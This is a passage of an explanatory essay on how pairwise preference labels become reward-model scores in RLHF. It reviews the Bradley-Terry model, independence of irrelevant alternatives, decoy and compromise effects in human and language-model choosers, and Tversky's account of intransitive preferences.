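# Context, decoy and intransitivity effects in pairwise preference data

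## How pairwise labels become scores, and what that assumes

Pairwise preference data record which of two options someone preferred. Statisticians and psychologists have worked with such data since the 1920s, and AI developers now train language models on them. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one, and that pick is a pairwise label. The usual method turns many labels into one score per response, which makes sense only if a response's standing does not depend on which response it is compared with. Research on human choice gives reasons to doubt this. The preference between two options can change with the other options available, which is called a context effect. A decoy is an added option that hardly anyone chooses but that changes the choice between the others. Preferences can also be intransitive, meaning they form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C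 beats A.

### From a click to a score

*On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert's lecture from a course on training language models, describes how developers collect the labels. Annotators for early versions of Anthropic's Claude rated each comparison on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to favour one response, while the public evaluation site Chatbot Arena gave its users a tie option. Sometimes a language model, called an LLM judge, compares the responses instead of a person. Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces the judgement to one chosen and one rejected response before training, so "slightly better" and "much better" become the same label.

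Developers use the labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Developers first train a language model to imitate good example responses. They then train a separate reward model on the pairwise labels to assign a number to any response to any prompt. Finally, they train the language model again to produce responses with high numbers. At this stage researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The human input can be surprisingly small. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) puts it at under a hundred thousand bits in some cases, and a chosen/rejected label carries at most one bit.

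Getting from labels to numbers takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The predominant one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(A)$ for the score of response A. Then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of winning, and that chance approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Equivalently, the log odds of A beating B, which are the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's, equal $r(A)-r(B)$. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues,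 2026) therefore describes the scores as fixed only up to an added constant.

Fitting a reward model means looking for the scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible. For labels $k=1,2,\dots$, each with a prompt $x_k$, a chosen response $y_k^+$ and a rejected response $y_k^-$, the log-likelihood is

$$\ell(r)=\sum_k \log\sigma\big(r(x_k,y_k^+)-r(x_k,y_k^-)\big).$$

Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B and 70 choose A. If the two scores are equal, the log-likelihood is 100 log 0.5, or −69.3. It reaches its maximum of −61.1 when the predicted probability of choosing A is exactly 70%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.85 between the scores. Training software approaches this maximum in small steps. Each label contributes a gradient that moves the gap in favour of the chosen response, and the size of that gradient equals the probability the model currently gives to the opposite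 result. A label to which the model gave a probability of 95% contributes a gradient of size 0.05, and the opposite label would contribute one of size 0.95.

In a chess league, every player has many games, so one can estimate a score for each. Reward modelling uses the same formula, but a single response in a training set typically takes part in only one comparison. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast this with Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. No method could estimate a response's score from one comparison alone, and the reward model also has to score responses that no annotator has seen. Reward modelling therefore makes the score a function of the text. A neural network takes a numerical representation of the prompt and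 response and outputs $r$, so what it learns from one pair carries over to similar ones.

The last stage trains the policy to earn high scores without straying too far from where it started. Formally, the developer looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Raheja and Pochhi give the solution: the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that everything sums to one. Take the 0.85 gap from above. With $\beta=1$ the optimum raises the odds of producing A rather than B by a factor of 2.3. With $\beta=0.1$ the factor is about 4,800, and a preference that 30% of annotators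 did not share has become a near certainty.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. That is true for a developer who samples several responses and keeps the top one. Under the penalised objective, the sizes of the gaps between scores also matter, so the formula that produces them needs to be correct. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model, but it still makes the same assumption because its loss comes from substituting the solution above into the Bradley-Terry formula.

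### What the formula adds to the data

If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model must predict that A beats C 84.5% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. Each 70% result has log odds of 0.847, and these add up to 1.695, which corresponds to a probability of 84.5%. Hamilton and colleagues recount a derivation by Thomas Jech that needs no logarithms. It counts a win for A over C when A beats B and B beats C (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), counts a win for C over A when both results go the other way (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), and ignores all other cases. A's share of the counted cases is 0.49/0.58, or 84.5%.

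Jech thought this was the only correct way to compare teams that had not met, a claim Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". For one thing, the exact figure depends on the curve. The Thurstone-Mosteller model, which replaces $\sigma$ with the normal distribution, gives 85.3% from the same inputs, though in practice the two models usually fit about equally well. Both models make a bigger assumption, that results against B determine the result against C.

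### Choosing from two and choosing from more

The formula rests on a condition about choices from sets of any size, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 as the Choice Axiom. Under this axiom, the probability of picking A from a large set equals the probability that the pick falls within some smaller set containing A, times the probability of picking A from that smaller set alone. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) gives an equivalent condition, called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), in which the odds of A against B are the same whatever other options are available. Where IIA holds, every option has a positive strength and its share of choices equals its strength divided by the total strength of the available options, which reduces to Bradley-Terry when there are only two.

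IIA fails for text because many responses are near copies of each other. Xu and colleagues imagine a system that guesses a person's favourite pet, where half the people like dogs and half like cats, so they split evenly between "dog" and "cat". If "feline" is added, dog lovers still choose "dog", which keeps its 50%, while cat lovers split between "cat" and "feline", giving each 25%. The odds of "dog" against "cat" therefore rise from 1 to 2. A model that assumes IIA would instead predict a third for each, which would require some dog lovers to switch because a synonym for "cat" was added.

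Regularity, a weaker condition than IIA, still holds in this example. It requires only that adding an option never raises another option's share, and no share rose when "feline" was added. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* explains that every breach of regularity is also a breach of IIA, but not the reverse. Regularity would fail if A took 50% against B alone and 60% once C was added, and experiments with decoys have produced results of this kind. A third condition concerns the order of the options. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* describes a family of models that give each option one number and let its chance of selection rise with its own number and fall with the others'. In these models, adding an option cannot reverse the order of the existing ones, so a decoy that does reverse it is evidence against all of them, whatever curve they use.

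IIA and regularity both compare choices from a small set with choices from a larger one, so a dataset in which annotators only ever see two responses cannot directly show a violation of either. In the pet example, each of the three pairs splits 50/50 and equal scores fit them perfectly, yet the three-way choice violates IIA. If pairwise preferences are extreme enough, however, they can imply that a larger choice would violate regularity. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. Each response then wins only 10% of the time against one of the others, so regularity would cap its share of a three-way choice at 10%, and three such shares cannot add up to 100%.

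Collecting labels on pairs also partly protects the standard method from errors caused by its assumption. Xu and colleagues trained reward models on responses from two language models, the terser GPT-3.5 and the more informative GPT-4. When annotators compared one response from each and a large majority preferred GPT-4's, the reward model scored GPT-4 higher. When they chose among one GPT-3.5 response and three from GPT-4, it scored GPT-3.5 higher. For example, if 70% of annotators prefer the informative style and pick at random among the three informative responses, each of those gets about 23% of the choices, while the terse response gets 30%. Xu and colleagues also report that two less common training methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, fail badly even on ordinary pairs.

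### No majority cycle is not enough

Pairwise data alone can still contradict Bradley-Terry, to varying degrees. The mildest requirement, weak stochastic transitivity, is that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Ties aside, this only rules out majority cycles. Under the same conditions, strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is more frequent. According to Fang and colleagues, it holds in every standard model based on score differences, including Thurstone-Mosteller.

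Bradley-Terry has a stronger requirement, that the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons, such as A against B, B against C, and C against A. We call this total the cycle sum. It is zero when log odds are differences of scores, because each score is added once and subtracted once. Conversely, if every cycle sum is zero, we can construct the scores by giving any one response a score of zero and every other response its log odds against that one. Because the loops through the chosen response sum to zero, the score differences match the log odds for all the remaining pairs. Zero cycle sums also imply strong stochastic transitivity. If the log odds of A over B and of B over C are both non-negative, the log odds of A over C are their sum, which is at least as large as either.

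Keep A over B and B over C at 70%, and vary only the third pair:

| A beats C | Majority cycle? | Strong stochastic transitivity? | Cycle sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | yes | fails | 2.10 |
| 60% | no | fails | 1.29 |
| 75% | no | holds | 0.60 |
| 84.5% | no | holds | 0 |
| 95% | no | holds | −1.25 |

When A beats C 60% of the time, the majority ranking is A, B, C, but no three scores fit the data. The first two results put A 1.69 above C, while the third puts it 0.41 above. At 75%, even strong stochastic transitivity holds, but still no scores fit. At 95%, the mismatch is in the other direction, because A beats C more often than the formula allows. All three cases would pass a check for majority cycles. A small non-zero sum, however, is weak evidence against one score per response. Data that follow Thurstone-Mosteller exactly would give −0.06 here, and that model also gives each response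 a single score.

The number of ways preference data can depart from Bradley-Terry grows quickly with the number of responses. Fang and colleagues count $n(n-1)/2$ free probabilities among $n$ responses, but only $n-1$ free scores. With ten responses, that is 45 probabilities and 9 scores, so the data can depart from the model in 36 independent ways. These departures can be detected only when the comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A. Reward-model training sets typically contain no loops because each response appears in only one comparison.

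All these conditions concern probabilities. Single labels are much noisier, so a cycle among them does not refute the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton and colleagues restate the zero cycle sum as the product rule, under which the chance of seeing A beat B, B beat C and C beat A equals the chance of seeing the reverse cycle. In the 84.5% row, where Bradley-Terry holds exactly, one label per pair yields a cycle in one direction or the other about 15% of the time. With three equally good responses, the figure is 25%.

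A good fit can be just as uninformative. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley-Terry scores always exist for a dataset whose winning and losing responses are drawn independently of each other for each prompt. Developers sometimes build pairs roughly this way. Lambert describes prompting a model once with a constraint, such as "all lowercase", and once without, then marking the response that obeys as the winner. When the draws are independent, the labels satisfy Bradley-Terry because of how the developer made them, so the fit is not evidence about how people choose.

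### Biases that behave like scores

The most awkward consequence of the cycle sum concerns errors it cannot register. Suppose annotators reward length, so that each response gets a bonus $b$ on top of its quality $q$. The log odds of A beating B become

$$\big(q(A)+b(A)\big)-\big(q(B)+b(B)\big),$$

which is again a difference of two numbers, one per response. Around any loop the bonuses cancel exactly as the qualities do.

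A bias toward length can completely reverse a ranking. If A, B and C have qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and length bonuses of 2, 1 and 0, annotators behave as if the scores were 2, 1.5 and 1. A then beats B 62% of the time, B beats C 62% of the time and A beats C 73% of the time, even though C is best. Without the bonuses, the percentages would be the same, but with each winner and loser swapped. The cycle sum is zero in both cases, so no consistency test can detect the bias, however many labels it uses.

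Whether the consistency test detects a bias depends on whether the bias attaches to the response or to the occasion. Fang and colleagues cover models with added terms for both. Home advantage in sport is an example of the second kind, and its counterpart in labelling is a bonus for whichever response the annotator sees first. Suppose three equally good responses are compared with A shown first against B, B first against C and C first against A. A first-position bonus of 0.4 makes each first response win 60% of the time, and the cycle sum is 1.2. The test therefore flags a layout effect, which swapping the order would expose, but does not detect the length bonus.

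If every response has its own free score, adding a length term to the model cannot separate quality from length. The score can absorb any fixed bonus for length, so the labels fit equally well however the total is divided between the two. Separating them requires information from outside the labels, such as pairs with the same content written at two lengths. Even then, someone has to decide whether the extra words made the response better.

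## How other options change a choice between two

A single fixed score for each option can account for a length bonus but not for a context effect. Psychologists and consumer researchers have mainly studied three context effects, usually with products that differ on two attributes, so that it is clear which product is better on each.

### Three places to put a third beer

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave students a choice between two six-packs. One cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100; the other cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Neither wins on both counts. The effect of adding a third beer depends on where it sits relative to these two (only the first of the third beers below comes from the experiment):

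| Effect | Third beer | Which beer gains | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | $1.80, quality 40 | the $1.80 beer | regularity, and so IIA |
| Compromise | $3.40, quality 90 | the $2.60 beer, relative to the $1.80 one | IIA; also regularity if its share rises outright |
| Similarity | $2.65, quality 71 | the $1.80 beer, relative to the $2.60 one | IIA |

The attraction effect is also called the decoy effect or asymmetric dominance. The third beer costs the same as the cheap one and tastes worse, so the cheap one dominates it, meaning the cheap one is at least as good on both attributes and better on one. The $2.60 beer does not dominate the third beer, because the $2.60 beer costs more. Researchers call the dominating option the target, the other original option the competitor, and the added option the decoy. Adding the decoy raises the target's share.

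In the compromise effect, the new beer is a serious option at the far end of the range, which makes the $2.60 beer the middle choice. People who are unsure how to trade price against quality are drawn to the middle.

The similarity effect works in the opposite direction, by splitting support between near copies, as "feline" did with "cat" in the pet example. The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed it in 1972, together with his elimination-by-aspects model. In this model, a person picks one attribute, with a probability that reflects its importance, drops the options that do badly on it, and repeats until one option is left. If price comes first, the $1.80 beer is chosen at once. If quality comes first, it drops out, and the choice between the other two is nearly a toss-up. With each attribute first half the time, the $1.80 beer gets 50% of choices and the other two get about 25% each. As with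 the pets, this violates IIA but not regularity.

Tversky's hypothesis was about one person choosing repeatedly, but cat lovers and dog lovers are different people. Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues show in *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects* that this distinction matters, because an effect can be present in every individual and absent in the pooled choices, or the other way round. They also find that Tversky's own evidence doesn't fully support his hypothesis. He predicted that each of two similar options would hurt the other's chances of being chosen, but much of his data, which came from individuals' repeated choices, supports this for only one of the two.

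The effects can also oppose each other. A decoy that closely resembles the target should help the target by being worse and hurt it by being similar. Davis-Stober and colleagues therefore distinguish between claiming that an effect can happen and predicting that it will. One solid case of the attraction effect is enough to refute regularity as a general law, but predicting which option a given set of labels will favor takes much more evidence.

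### The founding experiments

Huber and colleagues tested 153 business students on beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. They placed decoys so that each product served as the target for some students and as the competitor for others. In comparisons between different groups of students, the decoy raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points, ranging from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for televisions. The share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons.

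The same students' choices shifted much less when 93 of them repeated the task two weeks later without the decoys. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. Excluding the few choices of the decoy itself, 109 choices differed between the two sessions, and in 69 of those the student had picked the target when the decoy was present. Huber and colleagues attributed this weak result to students repeating their earlier answers.

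They also varied the decoy's position. A decoy that extended the range of the target's weak attribute, such as a $1.80 beer with quality 40, added 13 points. One that filled a gap on its strong attribute, such as a $2.20 beer with quality 50, added only 4. A decoy with quality 30 worked no better than one with quality 40, though it should have if a worse beer on the list made the 20-point gap in quality look smaller. People may instead compare options two at a time and count wins. The target beats the decoy outright, while the competitor beats the decoy on quality but loses to it on price, so the target would come out ahead even if people valued quality the same as before.

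Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who cannot settle a trade-off choose the option they can most easily justify, for example because it is better than another option or because it is in the middle. He promised some of his 372 students confidentiality and told the others that their class would evaluate their choices. In the beer category, a $1.90 beer took 31% of choices in the original pair, 43% when it dominated a third beer and 19% when its competitor dominated the third beer. Across the four brands tested, the gap between the shares in those last two cases was about 17 points larger among students who expected to justify their choices.

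The compromise effect was also large. Options gained an average of 17.5 percentage points when they were in the middle, and the effect was statistically significant in nine of eleven cases. A calculator with 16 functions and a 3% chance of needing repair received 26% of choices at the edge of its set and 48% in the middle. The result was mixed for a calculator with 24 functions, which received 45% in the middle but 36% and 47% in two sets where it was at the edge. Fear of having to justify a choice had strengthened the compromise effect in a pilot study but made almost no difference here.

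Simonson's calculator sets all contained three options, so they cannot show a violation of regularity, but they do show that the odds between two options change with the third. His apartment question is closer to a labelling screen. Students chose between a flat 11 miles away in very good condition (rated 90) and one 6 miles away in fair condition (rated 75), and split evenly. Another group chose between the same two flats after also seeing a description of an unavailable third, which was 1 mile away and in poor condition (rated 60). In this group, 66% chose the flat 6 miles away.

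### How general is the attraction effect?

The evidence against regularity comes mainly from the attraction effect. Davis-Stober and colleagues cite a 2006 survey by Rieskamp and colleagues that documents no other kind of violation. For decades, nearly all demonstrations of the effect used the same format, a small grid of numbers.

*The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) replaced the numbers with things people could see or taste. In one of its 19 studies, participants tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and some also tasted a grape version at half strength. Adding the weak drink lowered the normal grape drink's share from 53% to 39%, although the attraction effect should have raised it. The fall was just short of statistical significance. Other studies used photographs of hotel rooms and views, bruised fruit, jelly beans and popcorn. Across all 19, the target's share rose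 in three studies, by at most 5 points, stayed level in two and fell in 14. Most of the falls mean little, because the decoy took up to 13% of choices and some of those had to come from the target. Only the fall for bottled water was clearly significant.

Their cleanest test changed only how the probabilities were shown. About 500 people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, with or without a decoy offering a 23% chance of $507. When the probabilities appeared as numbers, the decoy doubled the share of the risky gamble, from 14% to 28%. When they appeared as shaded areas on a wheel, the share went from 24% to 26%. In a second experiment, with 791 people and different amounts, it went from 21% to 37% with numbers and from 34% to 35% with wheels. In a third, which used only wheels, some participants wrote down their own numerical estimates before choosing, but this did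 not restore the effect.

AI responses are text without quality ratings, so the most relevant result is a replication that Frederick and colleagues report in passing. A 1987 study by Ratneshwar, Shocker and Stewart had found the attraction effect with products that carried both numbers and verbal descriptions of quality. Frederick's team reproduced the effect with the original materials, but it disappeared when they used only the verbal descriptions.

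Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, reached a similar conclusion after 91 attempts to produce the effect across 23 product classes. They got 11 reliable results, about one in eight.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied the same year. According to Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, the effect replicates consistently when researchers keep the main features of the original design. This supports the original finding but is weak evidence that the effect extends to annotation, which does not follow that design. A 1999 study by Slaughter and colleagues, which Valkanova and Yordanov also cite, is better evidence that the effect occurs in other settings. It found attraction effects among people who judged job candidates on video, without any numbers. The study is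 not among the five realistic demonstrations that Frederick and colleagues list and failed to replicate, so numbers may not be strictly necessary for the effect.

Several groups have since found the opposite effect. In the best-known case, participants pick the largest of three rectangles, one of which is a decoy with nearly the same shape as the target but slightly smaller. Trueblood and colleagues (2013) laid the rectangles out in a row and found the usual attraction effect, but when Spektor and colleagues (2018) arranged them in a triangle, the decoy made participants less likely to choose the target.

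A 2025 manuscript, *Pair-wise Comparison Difficulty Mediates the Attraction Effect*, traces this to which comparisons are easy. In its first experiment, 42 students found two rectangles harder to compare when they stood diagonally than when they stood side by side. The second experiment used the triangular layout with every arrangement equally common and found no reversal. The target took 51% of the choices that went to either target or competitor. That average combined two opposite results, since the target took 56% when it was beside the decoy at the base of the triangle and 44% when the competitor was. The samples are small, but the pattern makes sense, because the option beside the decoy was easier to recognize as better than the decoy and was chosen more often.

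In *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, Liu and Trueblood found that context effects persisted even after people gained experience with the options. They were testing whether people who already know what they like are less susceptible, as they should be if people build their preferences on the spot by comparing what is in front of them. The participants were crowd workers, who are similar to the people who label AI data. They chose between counting jobs, such as four tasks with 12 objects each or two tasks with 24, and in some blocks they had to do the job they had picked. The context effects unexpectedly ran in the reverse of the standard direction.

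Davis-Stober and colleagues describe a review by Spektor and colleagues (2021) that groups the conflicting results by layout, how concrete the attributes are and time, with effects becoming more robust when people deliberate more. Davis-Stober and colleagues also report that individuals rarely show strong violations. McCausland and colleagues (2020) had 141 participants choose from every subset of a group of options, and tested whether each person's choices could come from consistent rankings that vary from one occasion to the next. They found strong evidence against this for four people. Other options can therefore change a choice, but the size and even the direction of the effect may differ between tasks.

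### Language models as choosers

Language models now do some of the labelling, so it matters whether decoys affect them too. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) adapted the Huber experiment to phones, frying pans, cars and houses. They tested GPT-3, T5 and Mistral 7B alongside versions trained to follow instructions. Their score is the share of prompts on which the model picks the target with a decoy present, minus the share without one.

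They conclude that such training introduces or amplifies human-like biases. The scores support this for two other biases they tested, but the decoy results are mixed. Mistral-Instruct scored 0.24 when the target was the more expensive product and −0.03 when it was the cheaper one. Flan-T5 showed the opposite pattern, scoring −0.18 and 0.20 respectively. Five of the eight decoy scores for instruction-trained GPT-3, T5 and Mistral models are negative.

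The score itself is part of the problem. A model that picked at random would choose the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, which gives a score of −0.17. The original GPT-3 model, DaVinci, scored −0.15 and −0.17, and its successor text-davinci-003 scored −0.02 and 0.08. Training could have made the model more susceptible to decoys, but it could equally have made the model stop choosing them, since a model that never chose the decoy and was otherwise unaffected by it would score zero.

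Valkanova and Yordanov got a clearer result by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo (the November 2023 preview) act as recruiters. In one prompt, the target is a nurse with three years of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and the competitor has six and three. The decoy has two and five, so it is worse than the target on both counts but worse than the competitor on only one. They tested six occupations and ran every order of the candidates, because both models strongly favoured certain positions or letters. The decoy raised the target's probability of being chosen in all six occupations for GPT-3.5 and in five for GPT-4 Turbo. The exception was mechanical engineers, where an effect appeared once the decoy had the same degree as the target. Adding a warning about decoys to the prompt did not remove the bias.

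The average effect was larger in GPT-4 Turbo than in the older model, and GPT-4 Turbo also tended to favour compromise candidates. Candidates whom the recruiter could not hire because they had no work permit still shifted the choice between the other two, though less consistently. Simonson's unavailable flat had the same kind of influence.

These candidates consist of two numbers, or a number and a degree, the format that produces the strongest decoy effects in people. Neither experiment had a model judge full responses. The models also date from 2023 or earlier, several generations older than the judges used in 2026. The results therefore show that a language model can have the bias, but give little idea of how large it is in current models.

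### Judging alone and judging side by side

Decoy effects require a third option, but other research shows that two options are enough to change what people care about. The behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee compared joint evaluation, where people see two items together, with separate evaluation, where each person sees only one.

In his dinnerware experiment, published in 1998, the small set had 24 pieces, all intact. The large set had the same 24, plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. People who saw only one set would pay about $33 for the small set and $23 for the large one. People who saw both would pay about $30 for the small set and $32 for the large one. The large set contains everything in the small one, so the people who saw both were right to value it at least as highly.

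Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 31 intact pieces is a lot, but anyone can see that broken crockery is bad. When people see the second set, they have a reference point and start to take the number of pieces into account. He found the same effect with two second-hand music dictionaries, one like new with 10,000 entries and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People valued the like-new dictionary at $24 and the torn one at $20 when they saw each alone. When they saw both, the values changed to $19 and $27 because they could compare the numbers of entries.

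Annotators usually judge two responses jointly, while the people who use the finished model mostly read one at a time. Length, the number of points covered and the number of sources cited are all hard to judge alone but easy to compare, so pairwise labels probably give them more weight than a reader would. Whether this is a problem depends on the attribute. A dictionary with twice as many entries is more useful even to someone who has never seen a smaller one, but doubling the caveats in a medical answer may not help its reader. Joint evaluation can also expose errors that neither response would reveal alone. For example, if two responses give different dates for the same battle, the annotator knows that at least one is wrong.

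If people give length the same extra weight whenever they compare two responses side by side, the labels contain another length bonus that no consistency test can detect. They then differ from the judgments people would make if they rated each response separately.

### What can reach a screen with two responses

The experiments above tested choices among options such as beers, gambles and job candidates, and none asked annotators to judge AI responses, so what follows is inference. A classic decoy is a third option, so a screen with only two responses has no room for one. Decoy effects can still occur when annotators see several responses at once or remember earlier ones.

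If an annotator ranks four responses and the developer splits the ranking into six pairs, each pair looks like an ordinary two-way label, but the annotator produced it with two other responses in view. If one of those is a botched version of response A, A may gain on response B. If the gain is roughly Huber's average of 9 points, a pair that would have split 50/50 splits 59/41, which is a score gap of 0.36 under Bradley-Terry. With $\beta=0.1$ in the training objective, that gap raises the policy's odds of producing A rather than B by a factor of 38. The true effect on text may well be close to zero, given the results Frederick and colleagues got when they removed the numbers.

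Ranking all the options protects against the vote-splitting that misled Xu and colleagues' reward models when annotators chose the best of four. Dog lovers still rank "dog" above "cat" and cat lovers do the reverse, however many synonyms for "cat" are on the list, so the odds for that pair stay even. This protection works when annotators have settled tastes, but not when an annotator thinks better of A because a worse version of A is next to it.

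A decoy might also affect later choices through memory, though this is more speculative. An annotator may see A against its botched version and, a minute later, A against B. Simonson's students could still see the flat they could not rent, so his result does not show whether a response from an earlier screen would have the same effect. Huber's retest suggests that it might. If the students really did repeat choices they had made two weeks before with the decoy present, the decoy was still affecting two-option choices after it had gone. People who label dozens of unrelated prompts an hour probably carry over less than Huber's students, though those who work through many pairs for one prompt may carry over more.

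A decoy that annotators never see together with A and B can still affect how a reward model scores A and B if the model trains on all the pairs. This effect comes from the dataset and does not require anyone's preferences to change.

Two other effects can occur without a third option, even a remembered one. The first is that some pairs are much easier to compare than others. Davis-Stober and colleagues describe an example that Luce and Suppes attributed to the statistician L. J. Savage. A child who is torn between a pony and a bicycle will almost always choose the same bicycle with a speedometer over the bicycle without one. Yet adding the speedometer hardly affects the choice between the bicycle and the pony.

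If the plain bicycle and the pony split 50/50, and the better bicycle beats the plain one 98% of the time, Bradley-Terry requires the better bicycle to beat the pony 98% of the time as well. A realistic figure might be 52%. With that figure, the cycle sum is 3.8, larger than in any row of the earlier table, and strong stochastic transitivity fails, although there is no majority cycle. Huber and colleagues made the same point about decoys in 1982, noting that if the target always beats the decoy and the competitor does not, no single scale can represent all three options.

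Pairs like these are easy to find in preference data. Two samples from the same model may differ only in one wrong date, and nearly every annotator who spots it will choose the correct version. The same error may barely affect the choice when the other response has a different structure and tone. The 98% reflects both how easy the difference is to see and how much it matters, and a score gap cannot separate the two.

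An attribute's weight can also depend on the response it is compared with. A response with six sources looks well supported next to one with none, but if the other response also has six, sources stop mattering and the annotator may decide on tone. If weights depend on the pair, the responses no longer all fall on a single scale, and the preferences can even form a cycle. This is Hsee's mechanism applied pair by pair, and it needs only the two responses already on every labelling screen.

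## Why comparing in pairs can produce cycles

### A rule that changes with the pair

Suppose an annotator judges responses on accuracy and clarity, each out of ten. Response A scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for clarity, B scores 7 and 6, and C scores 6 and 8. The annotator cares more about accuracy but knows that a one-point difference in accuracy could easily be a misjudgement. So the annotator picks the more accurate response if the two differ by at least two points on accuracy, and the clearer one otherwise.

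| Pair | Accuracy gap | What decides | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | clarity | B |
| B and C | 1 | clarity | C |
| A and C | 2 | accuracy | A |

B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. The annotator followed the rule perfectly and still produced a cycle.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, gave an example with the same structure. An employer compares job applicants on intelligence and experience. Knowing that intelligence scores are not perfectly reliable, the employer hires the more experienced applicant when two scores are within three points of each other. Tversky called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" means that the most important attribute decides first, as the first letter does in a dictionary, and "semiorder" means that differences below a threshold count as no difference.

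Fixed weights could never produce this cycle, because each response would have the same total in every comparison, and the totals always give a ranking. If a point of accuracy is worth two points of clarity, all three responses total 20. If accuracy is worth more than that, A beats both of the others, and if it is worth less, C does.

A cycle does not require a threshold, or an annotator who ignores information. In Tversky's more general additive difference model, a person looks at the gap between two options on each attribute, converts each gap into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. Option $x$ beats option $y$ when

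$$\sum_i \phi_i\big(u_i(x)-u_i(y)\big)>0,$$

where $u_i$ is the value of an option on attribute $i$ and $\phi_i$ is an increasing function that says how much a gap of a given size counts. Suppose the annotator squares accuracy gaps, because large errors are disproportionately bad, and multiplies clarity gaps by 0.75. B then beats A by 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and C beats B by the same margin, but A beats C by 4 − 3 = 1. If these margins are log odds, the winners take 62%, 62% and 73% of choices, and the cycle sum is 2.0. Every point of every gap has counted towards the result.

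Tversky proved exactly when this model avoids cycles. With one attribute, it always does. With two, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ must have the same shape apart from a change of units, so the cycle above would disappear if the annotator also squared clarity gaps. With three or more, every $\phi_i$ must be a straight line, and the model then reduces to one score per option. If even one of these functions is curved, some of the possible options form a cycle, though a particular small set of responses may not contain one.

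People have good reasons to compare attribute by attribute. It is easier to compare accuracy with accuracy than accuracy with clarity, and people can ignore attributes on which the options are about equal. Someone choosing between two houses may decide that they are about equal in style and location, and then only has to decide whether the larger one is worth the extra money. Tversky also expected the presentation to affect how people compare. Voters who hear each candidate's whole programme in turn are more likely to form an overall judgement of each, while voters who hear the candidates answer one issue at a time are more likely to add up the differences between them. By the same reasoning, a labelling form that asks which response is more accurate, then which is clearer, and then which is better overall may encourage attribute-by-attribute comparison, which can produce cycles.

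Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, applies the same kind of formula to uncertain outcomes. Possible states of the world take the place of attributes. A person who chooses one gamble imagines learning that the other would have paid more, and large regrets count for more than their size alone would suggest. Loomes and Sugden had gambles in mind, but the arithmetic also fits an ambiguous prompt. Suppose a prompt has three equally likely readings, and the quality of each response depends on which one the user meant:

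| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Response B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Response C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A is one point worse than B under two readings and two points better under the third. Their average qualities are equal, but an annotator who squares the gaps gets 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 in favour of A. By the same calculation, B beats C and C beats A. Any score based only on how likely each response is to be good, middling or bad would tie all three.

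### Small differences that add up

In the accuracy example, the annotator chose to disregard small gaps. People may also fail to notice them or consider them negligible. Tversky describes a buyer who wants the simplest version of a car, at $2,089. Power steering brings the price to $2,167, and the difference seems trivial. So does another $47 for a radio, and $64 for power brakes. The buyer ends up with a $2,593 car and may then prefer the basic one, because the extras together are not worth $504.

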